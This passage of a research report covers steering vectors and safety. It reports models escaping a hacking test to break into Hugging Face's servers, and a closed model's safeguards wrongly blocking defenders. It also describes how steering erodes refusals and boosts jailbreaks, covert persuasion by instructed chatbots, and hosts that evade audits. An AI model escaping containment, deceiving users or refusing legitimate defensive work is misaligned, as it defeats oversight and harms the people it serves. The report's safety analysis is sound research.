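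Steering Llama to make its answers more faithful to supplied texts caused the clearest accidental loss of refusals. The steered model complied with some harmful requests, agreed with toxic statements much more often and made worse moral judgements. This happened even when the software steered the model only on prompts that resembled a chosen pattern. Hallucination steering also changed political answers, moving Gemma to the left and Llama to the right. Across the experiments, these shifts ranged from 28% to the left to 25% to the right.

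Bias steering had different side effects. It changed hallucination rates unpredictably in Gemma and Qwen, and Qwen could give fewer stereotyped answers but agree with toxic statements more often. Steering only on selected prompts usually reduced side effects, but it worked poorly for bias because questions about people resemble ordinary requests, so the software often steered when it should not have.

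Siu and colleagues also found a precaution that takes little compute. In their standard setup, they rejected any steering setting that changed the model's next-token probabilities too much on harmless requests. Without this check, entanglement often more than doubled when they steered hallucinations or refusals.

### Harmless aims that weaken refusals

Two studies from 2026 tested directly whether steering for a harmless purpose makes a model easier to misuse. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) built one vector to reduce unnecessary refusals and another to make models answer in JSON, a structured format that other software can read. The first vector cut Gemma-7B's refusal rate on harmless requests from 18% to 1%. The second raised the share of valid JSON answers by 13 points in Llama-2-7B, 6 in Llama-3-8B and 12 in Gemma-7B.

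Xiong and colleagues then sent the models 400 harmful requests. The vector against unnecessary refusals raised the share that Llama-3-8B answered harmfully from 2% to 38.5%. Some increase is unsurprising, because that vector targeted refusals. But the JSON vector, which had nothing to do with safety, also raised Llama-2-7B's share from 0% to 11.5%. Steering also made deliberate attacks more effective. An automated attack that keeps rewording a request succeeded against Llama-2-7B 77% of the time without steering, 89% with the JSON vector and 95% with the vector against unnecessary refusals.

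Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, tested a wider range of vectors on six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. The vectors targeted traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness. On plain harmful requests, steering usually changed the rate of unsafe answers by less than 15 percentage points. When the researchers added simple wording to the requests to get around refusals, some vectors raised the rate by up to 57 points and others lowered it by up to 50.

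A vector's subject did not reliably predict its effect on safety. Steering towards sycophancy generally made models less safe, but steering towards cooperation with other AI systems made them safer. A deployer therefore has to test the steered model. Xiong and colleagues recommend repeating the safety tests whenever the vector, the layer or the strength changes.

Fine-tuning carries a similar risk. Xiong and colleagues cite Qi and colleagues (2023), who found that training on common, harmless datasets can weaken refusals. This matters for edited copies of Chinese models because their publishers mostly report results on political answers and general ability.

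### Why overlapping directions have this effect

If a model represents refusal partly as a direction in its activations, a steering vector that points slightly against that direction weakens refusals. Let r be the refusal direction, with length 1. Steering changes an activation's score along it as follows:

(h + αv)·r = h·r + α(v·r)

The last term is the side effect. It is zero only if the steering vector v is at right angles to r.

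Suppose each activation contains two numbers and the model refuses when the second is above 1. A harmful request produces (0, 1.5), so the model refuses. A vector intended to change only the format is (3, −1). Adding it at α = 1 changes the activation to (3, 0.5), so the model answers. If the vector were (3, 1) instead, a harmless request at (0, 0.4) would move to (3, 1.4), so the model would refuse it.

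Li and colleagues measured this overlap by cosine similarity. In five of the six models, it explained at least 85% of the variation in how much different vectors changed one attack's success rate. They found no relationship in the smallest model. In Qwen2.5-32B, a vector with a similarity of −0.1 would raise the attack's success rate by about 19 points more per unit of steering strength than a vector at right angles to refusal. In Llama-2-7B, the difference would be about 4 points. Larger models therefore appear more sensitive, although the same steering strength can push one model harder than another.

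A steering vector towards opposition to LGBTQ rights overlapped positively with the refusal direction, and it sharply increased refusals of harmless requests in the Qwen models. A deployer who wanted to reduce this prejudice would steer the opposite way, which could weaken refusals of harmful requests because of the same overlap.

The overlap may arise because the examples used to build a vector happen to differ in how compliant they are. It may also arise because models represent more concepts than they have dimensions, so unrelated concepts share some of the same numbers. Siu and colleagues offer this second explanation, called superposition, only as a hypothesis.

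The first few tokens of a response seem especially important. Xiong and colleagues found that steering changed token probabilities most there, where a model normally begins either an apology or an answer. A JSON steering vector makes an opening bracket more likely, and the model then tends to complete the structure.

### Repairing a steering vector

Overlap with a single refusal direction cannot be the whole cause. When Li and colleagues removed the component along that direction from their vectors, the average change in attack success shrank by only 15% to 25% in most cases. Refusal may depend on several directions, and later layers may recreate the removed component.

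Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, instead used optimisation to find a direction whose removal from the vector would restore refusals of harmful requests, keep the intended effect close to the original, and avoid extra refusals of harmless requests. The table shows the average share of harmful requests that succeeded across several kinds of attack.

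| Model | No steering | Original vector | Known refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

With the repaired vectors, the two Qwen models were safer than without steering, because the optimisation rewards additional refusals as well as restored ones. The averages don't show some of the remaining risk. In the worst case for Llama, attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time without steering, 51.2% with the original vector and 8.3% with the repaired one.

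This is good evidence that much of the damage is avoidable. But Li and Kasneci chose the three behaviours that were easiest to steer (accepting correction, seeking power and self-awareness), and none of them involves correcting bias. No one has run a comparable safety test on the steering vectors that Casademunt and colleagues used to recover censored facts.

### Filtering the training data

Developers can decide what a model learns before they publish its weights, after which they cannot control what others do with it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without documents related to biological threats. Their stronger filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8% of the main pretraining collection. A weaker filter passed flagged documents from the final training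 stage to a classifier, which restored many of them. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

The researchers measured the result with biology questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. The original multiple-choice test was easy to game, since always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. So they dropped questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, and also ran a version that did not show the options together.

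The filtered models knew much less about the removed subjects and performed about as well as before on unrelated ones. They also resisted relearning the removed knowledge through 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, whereas safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 300 million tokens is not many in absolute terms, and that anyone able to train for 100 steps could probably train for many more. They expect good training material to be the main obstacle. The public dataset and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to make, and genuinely dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. Their models were small and lacked the conversational training of a normal chatbot.

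A filtered model can also still use dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt, and filters make mistakes. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a classifier that caught 98% of the harmful material, but only 44% of what it flagged was harmful. The paper proposes confining dangerous knowledge to particular parameters during training so that the developer can delete them. This approach tolerates more labelling errors. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) instead removes individual tokens, because harmful passages often appear in otherwise useful documents.

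Most leading developers do some filtering, according to the same paper, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had published precise details of what their filters removed or how well they worked. Some filters do not specifically target dangerous knowledge. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from November, describes removing sexual content and personal data, and leaves tailored detection of individual harms for future work.

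### Why knowledge is harder to restore than a refusal is to remove

A model that refuses a dangerous request may still contain the information needed to answer it. Safety training mostly changes whether the model outputs this information, and a small later change can reverse that. This also explains why unrelated text in the prompt could recover censored facts from Chinese models.

If the model never learned a fact, changing how readily it answers will not produce that fact. Someone has to find the information and either train the model on it or put it in the prompt. Technical knowledge is also precise and comes from a small share of documents, so filtering the training data can remove most of its sources.

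Filtering does not work for every kind of harm. O'Brien and colleagues discuss earlier attempts to filter out toxic text, which sometimes left models less resistant to misuse. They suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies, such as writing insults or complying with harmful requests, which need no specialist facts. Filtering could therefore make a model less useful for building a biological weapon without stopping it from encouraging someone's violent plans.

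### Training against tampering

Developers can also make a finished model resist misuse through circuit breaking, which trains the model so that dangerous material scrambles its activations while ordinary text is processed normally. In experiments by O'Brien and colleagues, circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering when the model was asked direct questions. It also stopped the model from using dangerous information supplied in the prompt, which filtering could not do.

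But circuit breaking quickly lost its effect when the researchers trained the model further on ordinary encyclopedia articles. A company that fine-tunes such a model on its own documents could remove the safeguard without knowing it. The filtered models did not have this problem. Combining filtering with circuit breaking gave the best overall protection, though no combination worked when the researchers both retrained the model and supplied relevant documents.

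### Testing a deliberately worsened version

Since others will modify an open-weight model, testing only the original understates the risk. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of private versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss models, trained before the 2025 release to be as capable as possible in biology and cyberattacks. These versions performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the company's "High" risk level in both areas. They might have added slightly to the biological capability already available from other open-weight models.

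OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group reviewed the tests and agreed that the larger model did not reach the High level. Another open-weight model already matched or nearly matched the larger model's scores on most of the biology tests.

Such a test is more informative than checking whether the released model refuses, but it covers only the methods the testers tried, and people can keep improving on those after release. The comparison with existing open models can also miss a large increase in total risk, because no single release looks important if every developer adds only slightly to what is already available.

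### The dispute over releasing weights

In July 2026, after reports that US officials were considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* later put the number of companies at more than 150. The signatories accept that open models have "real and distinct risks", but argue that these models also let more people find and fix vulnerabilities, and that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use.

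Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Our position on open-weights models* (2026) that the company had never advocated a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". He rejected the claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop. According to The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models*, he also doubts that wide access favours defenders, particularly in biology. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, but defences could take years to build. He called for controls on powerful chips, action against large-scale copying of models through their answers, and mandatory safety tests for sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

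Both sides have commercial interests, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and Nvidia sells the chips that run open ones. Their arguments also concern different risks. In cybersecurity, defenders need much the same knowledge as attackers and can often fix the flaws they find. In biology, the knowledge needed for an attack may do little to speed up the defence.

An attack on Hugging Face that month supports the signatories' point about cybersecurity. OpenAI models had escaped from a test of their hacking abilities and broken into the company's servers. When Hugging Face investigated, the safeguards on a closed commercial model blocked its work, apparently because they misclassified the analysis as an attack. The company switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model. The case shows that refusals can obstruct defenders at a critical moment, but open weights are not necessarily the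 only solution, because closed providers could give verified defenders fewer restrictions.

Activists under authoritarian governments have a different reason to want open weights. In Journal of Democracy, Alex Gladstein, who works with the Human Rights Foundation, argues that dissidents who use a closed chatbot to plan a protest have to trust its provider with the plan. Governments can request user data, and employees or spies can steal it. Closed services also usually require a bank card, which many people do not have. Running a model on one's own computer avoids these problems, but Gladstein accepts that models small enough for a phone are not yet powerful enough to be the personal assistants activists need.

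His argument depends on privacy and access, not on a model's willingness to help with weapons. A developer could filter biological threats from the training data and still give activists nearly everything he describes. Filtering out knowledge of cyberattacks would hurt activists more, because the people who defend their computers need it too. An activist who chooses a Chinese model may first have to correct its censorship.

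### How far open models trail closed ones

The case for releasing a model also depends on what closed models can already do. WXXI News cites the International AI Safety Report, which puts open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones. O'Brien and colleagues, citing studies from 2024, put the gap at six to twelve months. The gap varies by task. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, says its open-weight Kimi K3 trails the best closed models overall but beats some of them on certain tasks, such as rebuilding software from scratch.

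The delay between closed and open-weight models gives defenders time to prepare. In May 2026, NPR reported that the most advanced closed models were becoming good at both finding security flaws and writing code to exploit them. If the gap stays below a year, open-weight models with similar abilities would arrive by about May 2027. Companies can use closed models to find and repair flaws before then, but once a model's weights are public, its developer cannot recall downloaded copies.

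## Deployers who steer a model without telling its users

Deployers can use prompts, token scores and steering vectors to add a slant as well as to correct one, and users see only the chatbot's answers. In experiments, biased assistants changed which products people chose and what they thought about political issues, and few shoppers noticed covert promotion. Outsiders can compare a hosted open-weight model's answers with those of the published weights, but this usually shows only that something differs, not what the deployer changed or why.

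### Shifting emphasis without forbidding anything

Camargo argues that testing a chatbot tests a whole system, not just the model. The answers also depend on the hidden system prompt, any documents the software retrieves, changes to the activations or token probabilities, and the sampling settings. For example, GLM 5.2's answers to politically sensitive questions differed starkly between its developer's service and a foreign host. A claim that a model "leans left" is therefore incomplete without the service and the date of the test.

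Censorship that makes certain words impossible leaves a pattern that a persistent tester can find, but a policy that only shifts emphasis leaves no such pattern. Camargo gives the example of a question about regulation. One answer might stress consumer protection and accountability, another might stress compliance costs and lost flexibility, and both could be accurate. Suppose a model normally gives each kind of answer half the time, and a deployer raises the share that stress costs to 70%. A user who asks once still gets a defensible answer and sees no sign of the policy. To detect it, someone would have to collect many answers and count how many there are of each kind.

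Camargo, who works for a Brazilian consultancy, describes several hypothetical uses of such a policy. A government could require chatbots to favour an official framing on chosen subjects while leaving other answers alone. A deployer could steer the model more strongly when it expects a user to be receptive. In what Camargo calls Probability Placement, a commercial deal makes the assistant more likely to mention a product, rank it first, call it reliable or dwell on a competitor's faults. The user sees ordinary advice and no separate advertisement. Camargo reports no experiments and does not claim that major providers do any of this.

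*Unknown Unknowns* (2026) lists ten kinds of hidden intention that could shape a chatbot's answers, including political framing and covert promotion. Another is steering users away from sensitive topics to protect an institution's reputation, which a user could easily mistake for a safety precaution.

### Why the answers alone do not reveal the cause

Camargo's proof that a deployer can reach any desired set of token probabilities matters for anyone trying to trace a bias. Suppose a model can complete the sentence "The new rule is" only with "protective" or "costly".

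1. The base model chooses "protective" 70% of the time and "costly" 30% of the time.
2. A deployer wants 40% and 60%. With λ = 1, the required scores are log(0.40/0.70) = −0.56 for "protective" and log(0.60/0.30) = 0.69 for "costly".
3. Multiplying each probability by the exponential of its score gives 0.70 × 0.57 = 0.40 and 0.30 × 2 = 0.60, which already add up to 1.
4. Another developer trains a different model that chooses the words 40% and 60% of the time, and its deployer adds no scores.
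5. Both systems now produce the two words at identical rates. An outsider could collect a million answers without learning which system produced them.

The argument works for any vocabulary, as long as the base model gives every wanted word a nonzero probability. Camargo calls this observational non-identifiability, because the same observations fit at least two explanations and collecting more of them would not show which is correct.

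The proof covers only what an outsider can learn from the answers. If the deployer says it runs a particular open-weight model, anyone can run the published weights, find 70% and 30%, and conclude that the service does something different. Camargo adds that token probabilities, response times or access to the servers could narrow down the cause. A hidden prompt might also leak, but a change to the logits involves no text that could be extracted.

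The proof also assumes that the deployer imitates the other model perfectly. Real interventions are cruder and can leave clues. Political steering vectors made many Turkish answers unusable while barely affecting English ones. An auditor who saw this pattern might reasonably suspect a steering vector, but could not rule out bad fine-tuning.

### Grok's altered prompt

On 14 May 2025, someone changed the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X. The change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", xAI said in a statement quoted in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). For several hours, Grok brought up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's statistics. xAI said the change had bypassed its usual review process, according to Bloomberg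 Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt for an incident that February, according to The Decoder (2025).

The May incident shows how much a short instruction can do without retraining, and why a clumsy one is easy to catch. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* notes that users discovered the problem and that the false claims had no connection to their questions. If the instruction had applied only when someone asked about South Africa, far fewer people would have had reason to suspect it. Even after users noticed the false claims, the public depended on xAI to identify the prompt as the cause, since retraining could have produced the same replies.

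xAI both developed and deployed Grok. There are milder examples of third parties altering how open-weight models answer. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, examined 37 hosted versions of two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B. Two of the hosts state in their documentation that they add a system prompt of their own. This is not covert, and Mei and colleagues report no political or commercial purpose, but people who use an app built on such a host are unlikely to read the host's documentation.

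A host can also change a model's political answers by accident, as Perplexity did when it served a compressed version of R1 1776 in which the censorship had returned. A subtle, deliberate slant would be much harder to discover than any of these changes, so public cases are a poor guide to how common undisclosed steering is.

### How far biased assistants change choices

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book to receive after the study. The researchers marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others talked to a chatbot running on one of five models, including the open-weight DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3 235B.

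The detection score in the table is an average over participants. Each participant's score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias.

| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that displayed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
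| Chatbot with an instruction to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuading chatbot with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with an instruction to persuade covertly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Choosing at random would have produced a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Compared with only displaying sponsored books first, instructing the model to persuade raised the share of sponsored books chosen by 34 percentage points, while instructing it to persuade covertly raised the share by only 14. Hiding the persuasion therefore removed more than half of its effect, but covert persuasion still changed the choice of about one participant in seven. Only 14.6% of the covert group reported noticing any bias.

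The labels and the warning helped people identify the promoted books, but the fall in sponsored choices, from 61.2% to 55.5%, was not statistically significant. A legal duty to disclose paid promotion might therefore inform users without protecting them much. Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences between the five models, so a deployer would not need a closed model to persuade people this way.

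The stakes were low. When the researchers offered participants a dollar instead of the book, 30% to 39% in each group kept the book. That share fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasion groups after participants learned which books were sponsored. People might resist persuasion more when choosing a medical treatment or a political party, where they have more knowledge or firmer views.

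### How far they change opinions

Political opinions can shift too. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that favoured one side. The assistant affected both the opinions in their posts and those they gave in a survey afterwards.

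*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two later experiments in which 2,582 participants saw biased suggestions for completing their sentences. Their attitudes moved towards the assistant's position. The issues included the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions and standardised testing in education, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Sterling Williams-Ceci, one of the researchers, told PsyPost that AI writing assistants already offer autocomplete suggestions in Gmail, Google Docs and social media.

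Talking with a biased chatbot can have similar effects. In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Democrats discussed topics on which conservatives usually hold a clear position. Compared with Democrats who used a neutral chatbot, those who used a liberal one became less supportive of the conservative position (p = 0.02), and those who used a conservative one became more supportive (p = 0.007). The conservative chatbot had no significant effect on Republicans, probably because they already agreed with it.

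These are controlled experiments, so they are good evidence that a biased assistant can change people's opinions. But participants in the writing experiments took the surveys straight after the task, so the results do not show whether the change lasts. The assistants were also clearly biased, and a deployer who moved a chatbot's emphasis from 50% to 70% might have a much smaller effect on each user, though the same shift could reach many people.

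### Comparing a host's answers with the published weights

An outsider who has the published weights can send the same prompts to a host and to a local copy of the model, then compare the answers. Individual answers vary because of sampling, so the comparison has to be statistical. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, measured how similar two answers are by counting the positions at which they have the same character. They then calculated

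distance = S(reference, reference) + S(host, host) − 2 × S(reference, host)

where S is the average similarity between two answers to the same prompt, drawn from the groups in brackets. If pairs of reference answers match at 6 positions on average, pairs of host answers match at 6, and mixed pairs match at 4, the distance is 6 + 6 − 8 = 4. If both groups came from the same model, mixed pairs would also match at about 6 positions and the distance would be close to zero. To judge whether a distance could be due to chance, an auditor can shuffle the answers between the groups many times and count how often the shuffled groups are at least as far apart.

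In simulations, the test used about ten answers per prompt and detected changes such as compression and watermarking with a median success rate of 77.4%. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues then tested 31 versions of four Llama models hosted by nine companies. Eleven of the 31 differed from the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's versions failed every test, and its Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed changes that could affect the answers.

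The test could not identify the causes, and nothing suggests that any of the 11 hosts had added a political or commercial slant. Compression or different sampling settings are more likely causes, since services ordinarily use both. Liang also co-founded Together AI, whose versions all passed. Gao and colleagues say they did not share the results with any tested company before publication.

Newer tests are harder for a host to recognise. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) took questions from real chatbot conversations and asked the host each one only once. For each question, they generated 100 answers from the published weights and ranked the host's answer among them by how unusual its word choices were. If the host serves the published model, its answer is equally likely to land at any rank. If its answers usually land near one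 end, it is not serving that model.

Zhu and colleagues' test reliably detected three hidden prompts that told two models to ignore their safety training. It also detected fine-tuning after a single pass through 500 examples. On live services, it flagged two of the four combinations of host and model tested. A mild political instruction would probably be harder to detect than a prompt that removes refusals, because it should barely change answers to most ordinary questions.

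### Honest differences between hosts

Hosts also differ in legitimate ways, such as in their penalties for repetition and their temperature settings, which control how often a model picks less likely words. Mei and colleagues recalibrated both earlier tests to tolerate this range of settings. With 200 requests for short answers, neither recalibrated test ever caught a host that secretly used another model for 10% of its answers.

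API-TAIL, the alternative from Mei and colleagues, measures how surprising each answer is to the model that the host claims to serve:

z = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / usual variation

A word's surprise is the negative logarithm of its probability, and an answer's surprise is the sum over its words. If an answer's surprise is 66, and the model's own answers would average 50 with a standard deviation of 4, its z-score is 4. The method first adjusts the temperature until the z-scores of the whole batch average about zero, then counts the answers with z-scores above 3. For short Qwen answers, it flags a host if the count is more than 7 out of 200.

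API-TAIL caught a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 tests. It raised false alarms in at most 6.9% of audits on 26 ordinary hosted versions. Each audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges.

However, it is designed to catch a cheaper model mixed in with the real one, which makes individual answers stand out. A hidden prompt or steering vector can shift all the answers together, and the temperature adjustment removes part of any such shift. Mei and colleagues also count a default system prompt as a legitimate setting. A host that steered all its answers mildly might therefore pass.

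API-TAIL's detection rates varied widely between the two hosts that add their own prompts. It flagged one in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones, and the other in 0.4% and 53%. The second host also compressed the model's weights heavily and ignored the temperature that users requested, so its prompt may not have caused those flags.

### What these comparisons miss

A host could steer the model's answers only on certain subjects. If it changes only answers about one political party, and one question in 1,000 concerns that party, a random sample of 200 questions has only an 18% chance of including one. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) warns that passing such a test does not certify that a host serves the model faithfully, because the result applies only to the prompts tested. An auditor who suspects a particular slant should compare the host's answers to many questions on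 that subject with answers from the published weights.

Camargo suggests a further check for commercial steering. The auditor repeatedly asks the chatbot to compare brand A with brand B, then brand B with brand A, and counts the recommendations. Swapping the order cancels any preference for whichever brand comes first in the question. If the published weights show no preference but the host's chatbot recommends A more often, the preference must come from something the host changed.

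A dishonest host can also try to defeat the audit. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes hosts that recognise test questions and send them to the genuine model, or randomly mix genuine and altered answers. Zhu and colleagues chose ordinary questions partly for this reason, but they have not tested their method against a host that knows how it works.

For a closed model, the public has no weights to compare against. *Real Money, Fake Models* compares unofficial resellers with the developer's own service, and one reseller's GPT-5 gave significantly different answers on two sets of questions. This comparison can expose the reseller but not a slant that the developer added, since that would affect both services.

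A difference can also be legitimate. A bank that builds a customer-service chatbot on Qwen will give it instructions and documents, so the chatbot's answers should differ from those of the unmodified model. The test is most useful for checking hosts that promise to serve the original weights. An outsider judging a finished product also needs to know what the deployer says it has changed.

### Published prompts and hardware attestation

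After the May incident, xAI posted Grok's system prompts on GitHub, so anyone can look for political instructions or notice when the wording changes. But readers have to trust that xAI runs the prompts it publishes, and the prompts don't reveal steering vectors, changes to token probabilities or edited weights. Publication is more useful when the model's weights are open, because outsiders can run the model with the published prompt and check whether the deployed chatbot gives similar answers. If it doesn't, the deployer has changed something else.

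Hardware attestation could provide stronger evidence. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer that can prove to outsiders which software it is running. Camargo proposes that it sign a record containing the time and a hash of the weights, the steering policy, the sampling settings and the serving code. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and almost any change to the file changes the hash. Anyone can hash an open-weight model's published weights and compare the result with the signed record. Outsiders cannot examine a closed model's weights, but they can see whether the weights have changed since an earlier record.

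Purely mathematical proofs could make special hardware unnecessary, but they have been far too slow. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove a single prediction by a small image classifier.

Attestation requires the deployer's cooperation, so it cannot expose a company that refuses. It also has to cover every component that can change the answer. A signed record of the weights would not reveal that other software had inserted sponsored documents into the prompt. The hash of a steering policy does not show what the policy does, and a prompt that favours one party can be attested as easily as a neutral one. Camargo therefore proposes that independent auditors read the policy itself.

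## Who is legally responsible for a steered model

Suppose a company downloads an open-weight model, adds a system prompt and a steering vector against racial bias, and uses the result to screen job applicants. In the EU and the US, the company bears most of the responsibility for how the tool treats applicants. The model's developer has separate, lighter duties. The EU's test for whether a modified model counts as a new one relies on training compute, and making a steering vector takes almost none.

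### Roles under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act treats a model and a system built on it separately. The provider of a general-purpose model, such as Qwen or Llama, is whoever develops it and offers it on the EU market, even from outside the EU. The provider of an AI system, such as a screening tool, is whoever develops it and sells it or puts it into use under their own name. A deployer is anyone who uses a system under their own authority, unless the use is personal and non-professional. A hobbyist who runs a modified model at home is therefore not a deployer in the legal sense.

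The company in the example is probably both the system's provider, because it built the screening tool for its own use, and its deployer, because it uses the tool on applicants.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists what the AI Act requires of model providers. They must document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training data and, if they are outside the EU, appoint a representative there. Providers of free and open-source models need only adopt the copyright policy and publish the summary. To qualify for this exemption, they must publish the weights and let anyone use, change and share the model without payment. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations.

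The exemption leaves the hiring company with less information, because the developer of a smaller open model doesn't have to write the document that explains the model's limitations to companies that build on it.

### When a modifier becomes a model provider

Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the EU AI Act does not settle who must comply after someone modifies a general-purpose model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) address this gap by treating a modifier as the provider of a new model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

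A common estimate of training compute is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

If the 30-billion-parameter model learned from 10 trillion tokens, its training took about 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and the threshold is a third of that, or 6 × 10^23 FLOP. To make the steering vector, the company might run the model on 1,000 texts of 100 tokens each. Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, so this would take about 6 × 10^15 FLOP, which is 100 million times less than the threshold.

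Ordinary fine-tuning also falls far short. Each token takes about as much compute in full fine-tuning as in the original training, so a modifier would need more than a third as many tokens to cross the threshold. Nous Research used about 106 million tokens, counting both passes, to make its "Western" copy of Qwen. A third of 10 trillion tokens is about 30,000 times that number.

Compute is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed, because a vector that takes little compute to make can greatly weaken a model's refusals, as Xiong and colleagues found. A regulator could argue that such a change significantly affects risk, even if it took little compute. But the European Commission says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, and that it will base its enforcement on the guidelines. The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of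 Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The high threshold is sensible because a company that corrects a bias should not have to take on a developer's paperwork. Even above the threshold, a modifier need only document the modification and its training data. For a bias correction in hiring, the gap in the modifier's duties matters less than it seems to, because other duties apply to the screening tool.

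### Duties that come with the hiring system

The AI Act classifies systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. Providers of these systems must manage risks, examine their data for bias, document the system, design it for human oversight and test its accuracy before use. Deployers must monitor the system, keep its logs and tell applicants that they are using it. A rejected applicant can ask for an explanation of the system's role in the decision. In the hiring experiment by Karvonen and Marks, however, the models' explanations never mentioned race or gender, so such an explanation might not expose discrimination.

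These duties are not yet in force. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. According to the National Law Review, it postponed the duties for high-risk employment systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the same new date for stand-alone high-risk systems.

A company that starts with someone else's finished system can also become its provider. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* sets out when this happens. The table applies that article and the definitions and guidelines above to variations on the example.

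| What the company does | Its likely role in the EU |
|---|---|
| Builds a screening tool from downloaded weights and uses it | Provider and deployer of a high-risk system |
| Buys a finished screening tool and uses it unchanged | Deployer |
| Buys a finished screening tool and adds a steering vector the seller did not plan for | New provider, if the change affects compliance with the Act |
| Buys a general-purpose chatbot and uses it to reject applicants | New provider, because the new purpose is high-risk |
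| Publishes an edited copy of the weights | Model provider only if the edit passes the compute test |

When someone else becomes the provider, the original provider must supply technical documentation, disclose known failures and give access for testing. It can avoid these duties by clearly stating that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its component suppliers, covering the information and help the provider needs from them. Free and open-source components are exempt unless they are general-purpose models. Taken literally, this means a company that downloads Qwen for a hiring tool needs an agreement with Alibaba, which may not know that the company exists. It is unclear whether a standard licence would be enough.

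The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) in May. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office is preparing more guidance on substantial modifications and on responsibilities along the supply chain. That guidance may help, but until it is published, a company cannot be sure how large a change in steering strength would require a new assessment.

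Enforcement is also divided. The AI Office supervises the model's developer, while national authorities supervise a separate company that deploys a hiring system. A biased decision could therefore involve two regulators, each with access to only part of the evidence.

### Using data about race to correct bias

EU privacy law restricts the use of data about race, health, religion and other sensitive matters, which makes some bias tests difficult. The Omnibus adds Article 4a, which lets providers and deployers use such data, in exceptional cases, to detect and correct bias. They must restrict access, keep the data from other parties and delete it once they have corrected the bias. According to the recitals, companies should be able to use this permission while they prepare for the high-risk duties.

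The permission applies only if other data, including synthetic data, would not work. This condition matters for affine concept editing because Karvonen and Marks built and tested the edit without data on real applicants' race. A company would have a stronger case for collecting that data to check whether real applicants from different groups succeeded at different rates.

Article 4a also states that deployers have no duty to make this kind of correction. The duty to look for bias in a high-risk system falls on its provider, so a company that builds its own tool has that duty, but one that buys a finished tool may not.

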